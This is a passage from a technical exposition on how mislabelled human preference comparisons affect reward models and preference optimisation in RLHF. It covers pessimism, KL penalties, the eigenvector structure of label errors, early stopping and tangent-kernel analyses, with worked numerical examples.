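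### What sharing makes possible

Shared features also let a reward model learn from so few comparisons. In the example with two features, a fifth formatting comparison moves the formatting weight by 0.22, up if the list is labelled as better and down if the plain answer is. The step is the same size whether the label is right or wrong, and it affects every pair that differs in formatting. A model that stopped mistakes from spreading between prompts would also stop correct judgements from spreading.

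Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, worked out how many comparisons this sharing saves. Their model also scores each item by a weighted sum of known features. They assume that α of the items have independent feature vectors, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and that every other item's feature vector is a combination of those α. The scores of the α items therefore determine the rest. For n items that fall into r groups, with one independent feature vector per group, comparing on the order of r log r pairs is enough, whereas a table needs on the order of n log n. When all the items have independent feature vectors, α equals n and sharing saves no comparisons.

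With shared features, the comparison graph need not be connected, as it must be for a table of scores. Saha and Rajkumar replace the Laplacian L with the smaller matrix BᵀLB, where B expresses each item's features in terms of the independent ones. The eigenvalues of BᵀLB can all be positive even when the graph is in pieces, as it is for preference datasets. When they are, the comparisons determine all the scores.

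In a simulation with ten groups, their method needed almost the same number of comparisons to bring the relative error below one half as the number of items grew from 20 to 500. The three other methods they tested needed more comparisons as the number of items grew. Their method also had the best results on two real datasets, one with preferences between 20 cars described by six features and one with preferences between about 100 kinds of sushi described by seven.

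Their simulations are easier than RLHF in two ways. Each chosen pair received 1,000 simulated judgements instead of the usual one, so the win rates were nearly exact. The true scores were also a weighted sum of the features. If a reward model's features leave out something that people care about, sharing those features spreads the resulting error to other responses as efficiently as it spreads anything else the model learns.

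### Directions that no comparison tests

Zhu and colleagues give a guarantee for the error in the weights when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let û be the fitted weights, u* the true ones, n the number of comparisons and D the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖û − u*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √( (D + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

C is a constant, B is a limit on the size of the weights, and γ is the smallest curvature factor possible for the allowed scores. The subscript on the left means that the squared length of an error v in the weights is vᵀ(Σ + λI)v. Apart from the small term with λ, this is the average squared error in the margins of the training comparisons. The bound therefore guarantees that the model's margins for the compared pairs are right on average, with an error that shrinks like √(D/n).

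For a new pair whose features differ by z, the error in the margin is at most the same bound multiplied by √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z). In the example with 100 comparisons, Σ has entries of 0.96 for quality and 0.04 for formatting. With λ close to zero, the multiplier is 1.02 for a pair that differs in quality and 5 for a pair that differs in formatting. If no comparison differed in formatting, the multiplier for formatting would be 1/√λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks, and adding more comparisons about quality would not reduce it.

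To learn from comparisons how a feature affects reward, a model needs pairs of responses that differ in that feature. If both responses in every comparison were lists, the dataset would be full of lists, but every formatting difference would be zero. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) makes this a formal requirement. Learning from preferences requires good coverage of the differences between feature vectors, as well as the coverage of individual situations that is enough when a learner observes rewards directly.

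### A case where the best fit chooses badly

An error in an untested direction matters most when a language model goes looking for high scores. Zhu and colleagues construct a small example in which the best-fitting weights lead to a poor choice however much data there is. It has a single prompt with four responses. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. (A third feature is zero for every response and has no effect.)

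| Response | First feature | Second feature | True score | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | n |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Judges compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, and these test only the second feature. The remaining comparison, a₂ against a₃, is the only test of the first feature. Response a₃ is better by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model a₂ still has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the comparison is mistaken, and the best fit gives the first feature a positive weight. This raises a₂ above a₃, and also a₁ above a₄, which judges never compared with anything. A policy, or rule for choosing responses, that always picks the highest-scoring response then picks a₁ or a₂, each of which is at least 1 worse than a₄. Averaged over all outcomes, the loss stays above 0.1 however many times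 judges compare a₁ with a₂, because those comparisons can't correct the first feature's weight.

Their remedy is pessimism. A pessimistic policy ranks each response by the lowest score that is still plausible given the data, which is the fitted score minus a penalty. The penalty is the error bound multiplied by

√( (h − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(h − v) )

where v is a fixed reference vector. With v = 0, n = 10,000 and λ close to zero, this factor is about 100 for a₁ and a₂, about 1 for a₄ and 0 for a₃. The bound itself shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty on a₄ fades as data accumulate, but the penalty on a₁ and a₂ does not. The policy ends up choosing a₄, or at worst a₃, which is only 0.1 behind. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

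Pessimism's success depends on the reference vector. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to a₂. With that choice, the factor is 0 for a₂ and about 1 for a₁, but about 100 for a₃ and a₄, so the pessimistic policy goes back to choosing a₁ or a₂. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee is weak when the best response lies far from the reference in an untested direction. One comparison cannot establish which half of the table is better. Pessimism replaces that unreliable evidence with a preference for responses that resemble the reference, and in the original example those happen to be the better ones.

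Developers can apply the same idea without retraining a language model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a policy that samples several responses and returns the one with the highest conservative score. The policy's guarantee requires good coverage only for the best responses.

### Staying close to a reference policy

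In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) dispute that pessimism is necessary. RLHF usually subtracts from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the same model before reinforcement learning. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(ηr), where r is the score and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^η times as likely as it was. Under this limit, Wu and colleagues prove that using the best-fitting scores without pessimism requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best policy, the same order as the best pessimistic method.

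The number of comparisons also includes a factor of e^(2η), which is about 7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 5. And the guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the responses the reference policy produces. In the example with four responses, a₄ is in no comparison, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the reference policy can produce a₄. The two papers are more similar than they appear, since Zhu and colleagues had already described staying near the original model as a practical form of pessimism.

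A KL penalty limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't remove it. The flipped formatting label raised the margin of lists by 0.5. When a list and a plain answer are equally good, this multiplies the odds of the list by e^(0.5η), which is about 1.6 for η = 1 and 12 for η = 5.

### Well tested and wrongly labelled

Pessimism helped in the example because only one comparison tested the first feature. The penalty would have been just as large if that label had been correct, because Σ contains feature differences but no labels. Pessimism therefore protects against scarce evidence, whether right or wrong, but not against plentiful evidence that is wrong.

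Suppose that 50 comparisons each compare a plain answer with a list, that the plain answer is slightly better each time, and that annotators choose the list in 40 of them. Without a penalty on the weights, the fitted formatting weight is ln(40/10), or about 1.39 in favour of lists. If developers collect 5,000 such comparisons and annotators err at the same rate, the weight is still 1.39, but the pessimistic penalty on formatting falls to a tenth of its former size, so the pessimistic policy becomes more likely to choose lists. The KL penalty has the same limitation, because its guarantee also assumes that the labels follow the true preferences.

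Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore deal with the labels before applying pessimism. They assume that an adversary or careless annotators have corrupted at most a known fraction ε of the comparisons. Their method fits the weights, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst, refits on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Even when the data cover every direction well, their bound on the final policy's loss grows almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, the bound grows at least as fast as √ε when ε is small.

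This kind of trimming works when correct labels outnumber mistaken ones in each direction, but 40 of the 50 formatting comparisons are mislabeled. At the fitted weight, each mistaken label has a loss of 0.22 and each correct one a loss of 1.61, so the procedure would discard the correct labels first.

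## Why random errors mostly cancel and systematic errors do not

When many mistaken comparisons each shift a reward model's weights slightly, the total shift is roughly the sum of the individual shifts. Two annotators' mistakes add up in the formatting weight if both wrongly choose a list, but nearly cancel if one wrongly chooses a list and the other wrongly chooses plain text. A reward model has thousands of features, and mistakes that cancel in one may add up in another. Each feature can be followed separately by splitting the label errors along the eigenvectors of a matrix.

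### Splitting the label errors

The split is simplest for a squared loss, which penalises the squared gap between each margin and a target. We fix in advance which response in each comparison comes first. Let y be +1 if the label favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second, and let x now be the first response's feature vector minus the second's. The target for each margin uᵀx is then y. For small margins, the usual logistic loss behaves almost the same way, with targets of ±2 and a penalty on the weights four times as strong.

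Let K be the kernel matrix, the table of similarities xᵢᵀxⱼ between the n comparisons. An eigenvector v of K is a list of n numbers, one per comparison, that K only scales by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. If we scale each eigenvector so that the squares of its entries sum to 1, any list of labels y is the sum of the n eigenvectors, each multiplied by its projection vᵀy.

A feature has a large eigenvalue when the responses differ on it in many comparisons. Suppose formatting is unrelated to the other features, and m comparisons pair a list with a plain answer. The formatting difference is +1 or −1 in those comparisons and 0 in the rest. One eigenvector then has entries of ±1/√m in those m comparisons, and its eigenvalue is m. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, quality has an eigenvalue of 96 and formatting has one of 4. The other 98 eigenvalues are zero because a model with two features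 cannot fit labels along any other eigenvector.

Training fits the labels along each eigenvector separately. The fitted margins are

Σₖ g(λₖ) (vₖᵀy) vₖ

where g is the fraction of the projection that passes into the fit. With a penalty of strength ρ on the weights, a method known as ridge regression, g = λ/(λ + ρ). Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at time t gives g = 1 − e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this second formula to explain why neural networks learn some features much sooner than others.

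| Eigenvalue | Ridge, ρ = 10 | Gradient descent, ηt = 0.1 | Gradient descent, ηt = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Gradient descent and ridge regression both fit the labels almost completely along directions with large eigenvalues and nearly ignore them along directions with small ones, until gradient descent has run for a very long time. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) found almost identical error bounds for the two. They are still not interchangeable, because matching a given stopping time t would require a different ridge penalty, λ/(e^(ηλt) − 1), for each eigenvalue λ.

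The fit is linear in the labels, so if y is the correct labels plus a list of errors e, the fitted margins are the margins the correct labels would give plus the margins from fitting e alone. Each mistaken comparison has an entry of +2 or −2 in e, and all other entries are zero.

### One hundred mistakes in a thousand comparisons

Suppose all 1,000 comparisons in a dataset pair a list with a plain answer, and annotators mislabel 100 of them. The formatting eigenvector has entries of ±1/√1000, or about ±0.032. Each mistake therefore shifts the projection of e onto this eigenvector by 0.063, upward if it favours the list and downward if it favours the plain answer.

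If the mistakes have nothing to do with formatting, each is equally likely to add to the sum or subtract from it. The sum then behaves like a random walk of 100 steps, with a typical size of √100 × 0.063 = 0.63. If all 100 mistakes favour lists, the sum is 100 × 0.063 = 6.3. The systematic error is 10 times larger, and 10 is the square root of the number of mistakes.

The error vector e has length √(100 × 2²) = 20 whether the mistakes are random or all favour lists. Random mistakes spread the squared length evenly over 1,000 eigenvectors, so about 0.1% of it falls on the formatting eigenvector. When the mistakes all favour lists, 10% falls there. The other 90% depends on which comparisons the annotators got wrong, and usually looks much like random error.

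The projection is easier to interpret as a change in the formatting weight. With a negligible penalty, the weight changes by the projection divided by √λ, here √1000. The random mistakes move it by about 0.02 and the systematic ones by 0.2, on a scale where perfectly consistent labels would give a margin of 1. Collecting more data at the same error rate widens the gap:

| Comparisons | Mistakes | Typical shift if mistakes are unrelated to formatting | Shift if all favour lists |
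|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

Mistakes can cause a systematic shift even if they don't all favour the same kind of answer. If 60% of them favour lists and 40% favour plain answers, the shift is 0.04. With 1,000 comparisons, this is twice the typical random shift and would be hard to notice. With 100,000, it is 20 times the typical random shift. In a big dataset, a slight bias in the mistakes can therefore matter more than how many there are.

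### What random errors still cost

Random flips do not cancel completely on a feature that people care about. If the correct labels mostly favour accurate answers, most flips go against accuracy because there are more labels to flip in that direction. When every label has the same chance p of being flipped, a label that should be +1 averages (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. With a flip rate of 10%, the whole true signal shrinks to 80% of its size.

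Under the squared loss, this average effect multiplies every margin by 0.8 and leaves the ranking unchanged. In reinforcement learning, this scaling has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty by a quarter, so developers can undo it by weakening the penalty. Under the logistic loss, random flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. An extra 10% of flips turns a margin of 1 into 0.78 and a margin of 3 into 1.83, but the better response in each pair is still more likely to win.

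Random errors also do harm because their sum drifts from zero like a random walk, which matters most when data are scarce. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that policies lost more reward when a larger share of the training labels were close to coin tosses. More data reduces this effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that with M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K). Independent Bradley–Terry errors in the labels change a constant in the guarantee but not this rate. In the paper's experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the results followed the same law with and without such errors.

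### Common features are learned first

A systematic error does the most harm when it favours a feature with a large eigenvalue, because the model learns such features early in training and then relies on them. Lim and colleagues studied this in image classification, where a network can use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one of their datasets, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can therefore classify most of these images correctly from the background alone, but this shortcut fails on a test set in which the backgrounds are evenly mixed.

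In a linear network, directions close to a larger cluster of training examples provably have larger eigenvalues. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that a prediction depends on, showed the same tendency in a small nonlinear network, where only the features with the largest eigenvalues followed the background.

Longer training does not remove the imbalance. For clusters whose centres are at right angles and have length 1, the final weight on a cluster's feature has size π/(s² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and s² is the variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.9 and one with 10% gets 0.5. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. So the rare feature is at a disadvantage mainly when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as real responses do.

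The labels in these image datasets are correct, but models can still learn the shortcut because it usually predicts the label. Similarly, if lists are common in the comparison data and usually win, a reward model can learn to favour them long before it learns to check facts. Annotators who choose a worse answer for its bullet points add to the problem by strengthening the signal the model learns first.

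### Memorised mistakes and mistakes that spread

A large network can fit a wrong label without learning a general rule from it. Besides features that many comparisons share, it has features that are almost unique to a single comparison, such as a particular combination of words. A simple model of this gives each comparison a private feature of its own, in addition to the shared formatting feature. The kernel matrix becomes

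K = ffᵀ + bI

where f lists the formatting differences and b is the strength of the private features. With only the private part, every comparison would be separate from all the others, as in a preference dataset where a table scores each response and no response appears twice.

If the model trains on the same 1,000 formatting comparisons, with b = 10, until it fits every label exactly, flipping one label moves that comparison's own margin by 2. It moves the margin of any unseen pair that differs in formatting by only 2/(1000 + 10), or about 0.002. The model memorises the mistake almost entirely through the private feature, which no other response has. But if 100 flipped labels all favour lists, their small effects on the shared feature add up, moving the margin of every such unseen pair by 200/1010, or about 0.198.

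The model memorises the part of a labelling error that lies along directions with small eigenvalues, so that part mostly affects the mislabelled pair. It learns the rest, along directions with large eigenvalues, as a general pattern and applies it to responses nobody compared. A reward model that fits its training labels perfectly may therefore carry very little of the random errors over to other responses, but much of the systematic ones.

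Small eigenvalues are only safe if new responses resemble the old ones. The flipped formatting label in the earlier example moved every list by 0.5, even though formatting had an eigenvalue of only 4. That mistake would go almost unnoticed in a test set where few pairs differ in formatting, but it would matter if reinforcement learning taught the language model to write lists constantly.

A network can even perform best after memorising random errors. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 pictures of cats and 2,800 of dogs, all correctly labelled, plus 1,400 pictures of cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks did not, and they performed best after fitting every random label.

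To explain how this is possible, they analysed a kernel that reduces to the same two parts, a shared part that learns the rule and a private part that fits individual labels. When training runs to the end, the private part acts on the shared rule exactly like a ridge penalty of strength b, measured relative to the shared part. A kernel with too little private capacity has to bend the shared rule to fit the random labels, so it does better if training stops early. Too much private capacity makes the model memorise labels it should have generalised from. In between, there is a single best value,

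b = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

where ε is the fraction of labels that are random and π is the usual constant. This is about 0.94 when 10% of labels are random and 5.3 when half are. At this value, fitting every label gives a lower test error than any stopping time with any other kernel in the family. The cost of a poor choice was small in the case they mapped, a few tenths of a percentage point between stopping at the best time and training to the end.

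The theory does not explain how deep networks come to behave like the best kernel. It also assumes the random labels are independent of the inputs. Private capacity would help little against labels that consistently favour lists, because the shared part can fit them too.

### A guarantee for early stopping

The best-known theorem concerns networks whose training stops before they memorise the labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) assumes that the inputs fall into tight clusters of roughly equal size. All the inputs in a cluster have the same correct label, though several clusters can share a label. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and different labels are at least δ apart. Up to a fraction q of the inputs in each cluster then receive wrong labels.

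The network has one hidden layer, starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on a squared loss. Suppose the network is wide enough, the clusters are tight enough, and q, the fraction of wrong labels in each cluster, is at most δ/8. Then after a limited number of steps, the network very probably predicts the correct label for every input near a cluster centre, including the training examples with wrong labels. If the two labels are −1 and 1, the gap δ between them is 2, so the theorem allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong.

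The proof splits the gap between the recorded labels and the network's predictions into two parts: the gap between the correct labels and the predictions, and the label errors. It then uses the Jacobian, a table of how each prediction changes with each weight. The Jacobian's singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix, which is the Jacobian multiplied by its own transpose. The correct labels are the same throughout a cluster, so the first part lies along a few directions with large singular values. Scattered wrong labels lie mostly along directions with small singular values, which gradient descent fits much later. To fit even one wrong label, the network must give very different outputs to nearly identical inputs, which requires a large change in its weights.

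Experimental results were consistent with this. Li and colleagues gave random labels to half the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network whose training was stopped early still gave nearly all the training images their correct labels. For 10,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

We can apply the theorem's logic to preferences by treating each comparison as an input and each kind of comparison, such as a better plain answer against a worse list, as a cluster. The theorem requires every cluster to have few mistakes, whether or not they are random, and systematic error breaks this condition. In the earlier case, annotators wrongly chose the list in 40 out of 50 such comparisons, so that cluster's error rate is 80%, far above the limit of 25%. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, those 40 mistakes are only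 0.4% of the labels. Within the cluster, however, early stopping would tend to ignore the correct labels, much as trimming the worst-fitting comparisons would discard them.

Pan and colleagues make a similar point about ratings of single responses. They let the chance of a wrong label depend on the input. The expected loss is then the loss on the correct label, weighted by the chance that the label is right, plus the loss on wrong labels, weighted by the chance that it is wrong. Where the chance of a wrong label is large, the wrong labels determine the direction of training. With only two possible labels, this happens once that chance passes one half.

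The theorem does cover a systematic error that stays below a quarter in every cluster. The network would still score the right response higher in each kind of comparison, although its margins could be badly distorted. The theorem guarantees only the sign of each margin, but reinforcement learning also uses its size.

### Noisy labels in preference optimisation

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the logistic loss. Its implicit score for a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce that response than the original model was.

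In one kind of error, every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. In another, each label is drawn from a Bradley–Terry model whose margins are divided by a number ω, so a larger ω makes all labels closer to random.

The theory covers a simple case in which each response is one of two tokens. Half of the prompts call for one token and half for the other. The feature vectors have length 1, and each group's vectors cluster around a different mean direction. A larger concentration parameter γ means tighter clusters. Only the last layer trains, and training stops before the loss has changed much.

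Under these conditions, the weights move along the difference between the average feature vectors of the two labelled groups. Random flips shrink that difference by a factor of about 1 − 2ε and add a sampling error of order √(log N/N) for N comparisons. The direction stays nearly right as long as the shrunken signal exceeds the sampling error. The theorem states that if

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N/N) )

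then, with high probability, the error rate on new comparisons is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of features. In less favourable data, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). With 40% of labels flipped, this factor is 25 times as large as with none.

The theorem's full conditions are far stricter than this summary suggests. Let φ be half the angle between the two mean directions. The theorem requires cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 0.2, and tan φ to be at most √(ln N), where N is the number of comparisons. Both can hold only if N exceeds e²⁴, or about 26 billion. The result is therefore more useful as a description of how errors scale than as a guarantee for any real dataset. Im and Li's tests with deliberately flipped labels used far smaller datasets and support the general pattern.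 Accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates, especially when the two groups were well separated.

Im and Li also suggest that the theorem would still apply if each comparison had its own flip rate, with ε set to the average, because the proof controls the total number of flips. This is reasonable if the flip rates are unrelated to the features, but otherwise the average can be misleading. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the average flip rate was 10% in both cases, but the error in the formatting weight differed by a factor of ten.

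### How little theory deals with comparisons

Few spectral results deal with pairwise losses, and most of the mathematics above comes from work on single labelled examples. *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels* (2023) derives how fast the ranking error falls as the amount of data grows, but it does not split label errors by eigenvector. *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms* (2017) extends eigenvalue-based stopping rules from the squared loss to the logistic-type loss of LogitBoost, a method that combines many weak predictors, but it treats single examples rather than pairs.

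The closest results come from research on DPO. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) derives how each training comparison changes the margin of an unseen comparison. The change is proportional to the similarity of the prompts' feature vectors and to a second factor that depends on how the responses overlap. A wrong label therefore pushes an unseen margin in the wrong direction most strongly when the prompts have similar feature vectors and the responses differ in the same way.

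Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, build a full kernel matrix between comparisons. They approximate DPO as a logistic regression in which each comparison's features are the gradient for the preferred response minus the gradient for the other. If some set of weights fits every label, long training converges to a direction that depends only on the comparisons hardest to fit. The number of these is at most the matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by the square of the smallest margin, measured with the weights scaled to length 1. In two small GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 comparisons, the top tenth of comparisons supplied about 11% of the total training weight at first and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data.

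Sasaki and Sato do not study label errors, but their result suggests a risk that a mistaken comparison will gain influence as training continues if it contradicts many similar ones, because that makes it hard to fit. A mistake that agrees with many others is easy to fit and shapes the model from the start.

These analyses also keep the kernel fixed, whereas real reward models change their features as they train. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a network learns the feature that determines reward, but that network trains on noisy numerical scores instead of comparisons.

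## How training changes which responses share an error

When developers train the whole network instead of only the linear head, the feature vectors of two responses may barely overlap at the start of training but overlap heavily by the end. A mistaken comparison can therefore affect different responses at different stages of training.

### One step on the reward head

Suppose first that only the head trains, and let x stand for a prompt again. Let h⁺ be the feature vector of the response that the label favours and h⁻ that of the other. One step of gradient descent adds ηg(h⁺ − h⁻) to the head. Here η is the learning rate and g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the strength of the label's push. For an uncompared response with feature vector h̄, Razin and colleagues derive the change in score:

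Δr = ηg ⟨h̄, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

The score rises if h̄ has a larger inner product with h⁺ than with h⁻, and otherwise it falls or stays put.

In the earlier example with two topics and a length entry, the short and padded answers about exercise were (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 4). If an annotator mistakenly prefers the padded one, h⁺ − h⁻ is (0, 0, 3). The two answers about mortgages, (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 5), have inner products of 6 and 15 with that difference. The push is 0.73 when a label contradicts a margin of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, this raises the mortgage answers' scores by 0.04 and 0.11, so the longer answer gains about 0.07 on the shorter one. A correct label at the same moment would have made the longer answer lose about 0.02 relative to the shorter one.

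The fixed-feature formula for the best fit also includes every other comparison that tests the same direction. A single training step leaves those comparisons out, so they offset the mistake only when training reaches them.

### The tangent kernel

When every parameter trains, the gradient of the score takes the place of the feature vector. The gradient ∇r(a) lists how much the score of response a would change if each parameter moved slightly. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients,

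k(a, b) = ⟨∇r(a), ∇r(b)⟩

and a step on a comparison between y⁺ and y⁻ changes the score of a by approximately

Δr(a) ≈ ηg [ k(a, y⁺) − k(a, y⁻) ]

For a reward model with a linear head u, the kernel has two parts. Let J(a) be the table of how each feature of a changes with each parameter of the network. Then

k(a, b) = ⟨h(a), h(b)⟩ + uᵀJ(a)J(b)ᵀu

The first part of the kernel comes from the head and equals the kernel for fixed features. The second comes from the network and starts at zero if the head does. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) mentions earlier work that splits the kernel similarly for models whose developers fit the head first and then train everything. At the start of training, the feature vectors come straight from the language model, so reward models in an ensemble begin with the same similarities if they are built on the same language model. Later the head grows and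 the feature vectors move, so both parts change.

Suppose that in a tiny network each feature passes through two weights in a row, v and w, so that its overall weight in the score is vw and its strength in the tangent kernel is v² + w². If both formatting weights start at 0.5, the overall weight is 0.25 and the strength is 0.5. If earlier comparisons raise both to 1, the overall weight is 1 and the strength is 2. A mistaken label about formatting now moves the overall weight four times as far as the same push would have at the start. In this network, errors spread most readily along features that already have large weights in the score.

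### When the kernel stays nearly fixed

If we treat the kernel as constant, the formulas for fixed features apply again, with gradients in place of feature vectors. Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the tangent kernel in 2018, showed that it stays constant when an infinitely wide network trains from suitable random weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a similar result for sufficiently wide networks that start from pretrained weights, including transformer decoders, the type of network behind most chatbots.

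Real networks have a finite width, so their gradients can change during training. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for describing fine-tuning with fixed gradients. The change in the model's output must be close to what the gradients predict, and the gradients must stay close to their starting values. They proved that both conditions hold for a wide network if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task, because training then has little left to change. A suitable prompt can make this true by turning the task into filling in a missing word, which the model can already do.

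A newly added head breaks the assumption behind this proof. Before training, a reward model with a new head typically gives both responses similar scores, so every comparison pushes with a strength of about one half, however good the underlying language model is. Experiments by Malladi and colleagues also suggest this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. With prompts, 8 of the 14 tasks met both conditions fairly consistently, although the thresholds were generous. The kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by less than twice their original size on average. With a new head, the kernel's accuracy fell up to 16 points short of ordinary fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with prompts was only 3 points, even though they had fitted the head before training the rest of the model.

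Keeping the weights close to their starting values also helps keep the linear approximation accurate. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the pretrained weights. Under a squared loss, the weights can then move at most a distance proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ by time t, and this expression never exceeds 1/λ. Without the penalty, the limit grows in proportion to t. The paper's bound on the gap between the model and its linear approximation keeps growing with training time in either case, so the approximation is safest for short runs.

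Their measurements on RoBERTa broadly agree. On a sentiment task, the distance between the two models' outputs was 1.7 with the strongest penalty and 3.4 with the weakest. It was 2.8 with no penalty, so the distance doesn't always grow as the penalty weakens. Accuracy was also more than two points lower with the strongest penalty than with none.

Larger language models may change less. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the kernel of the roughly three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples before and after reinforcement learning, and concluded that the model's representations had stayed largely unchanged. But that model was trained to write responses and had no reward head.

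*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes only that the pattern of which examples influence which stays roughly the same, even if the kernel's values change. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) makes a similar assumption and cites Ren and Sutherland's tests of it on language models. Those tests covered supervised fine-tuning over limited training runs. For a reward model with a new head, the tangent kernel at the start of training is therefore a better guide to which responses a mistake will affect than to how much it will change their scores.

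### Two ways to compute a score

A reward model with a linear head is an explicit reward model. An implicit one, such as the model that DPO trains, takes its score from a language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues wanted to find out why implicit models usually rank new responses less accurately, so they started both types from the same language models and trained them on the same comparisons with the same loss.

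To derive the updates, they hold the hidden representations fixed. The explicit model then trains only its head, and its update is the formula for one step given above. The implicit model trains only its unembedding matrix, which has a row of weights for each token and turns a hidden representation into probabilities for the next token. Its update compares every token of the uncompared response ȳ with every token of the two training responses:

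Δr ≈ ηgβ² [ Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁺) ⟨hₖ, hₗ⁺⟩ − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁻) ⟨hₖ, hₗ⁻⟩ ]

Here hₖ represents the text before token k of ȳ, while hₗ⁺ and hₗ⁻ represent the text before token l of y⁺ and y⁻. For either training response v, the coefficient is

ρₖₗ(v) = 1[ȳₖ = vₗ] − π(ȳₖ | before vₗ) − π(vₗ | before ȳₖ) + Σ_w π(w | before ȳₖ) π(w | before vₗ)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over all tokens w. The value of ρ is positive when the tokens match and can be negative when they differ. A negative value is most likely when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place, as with synonyms.

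Suppose a prompt has three one-word answers, and the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 40% each and "no" 20%. A label says that "yes" is better than "no". If we add up the coefficients for both training responses, the score changes by +0.8 for "yes", −1.2 for "no" and −0.2 for "sure", all times the same positive factor. "Sure" means the same as "yes", but its score falls because the probabilities must sum to one and "yes" gains more than "no" loses. In an explicit model, the score of "sure" would rise if its feature vector were more like that of "yes" than that of "no".

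The score of any fourth answer would also change by −0.2, whatever the answer meant. Razin and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem, assuming fixed representations, single-token training responses and a training set that both types of model can fit perfectly. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent brings both models' training loss to zero. But on comparisons between tokens that appear in no training response, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every step, because the two tokens' scores always change by the same amount. In this setting, the unembedding matrix works much like a table of free scores, with one row per token.

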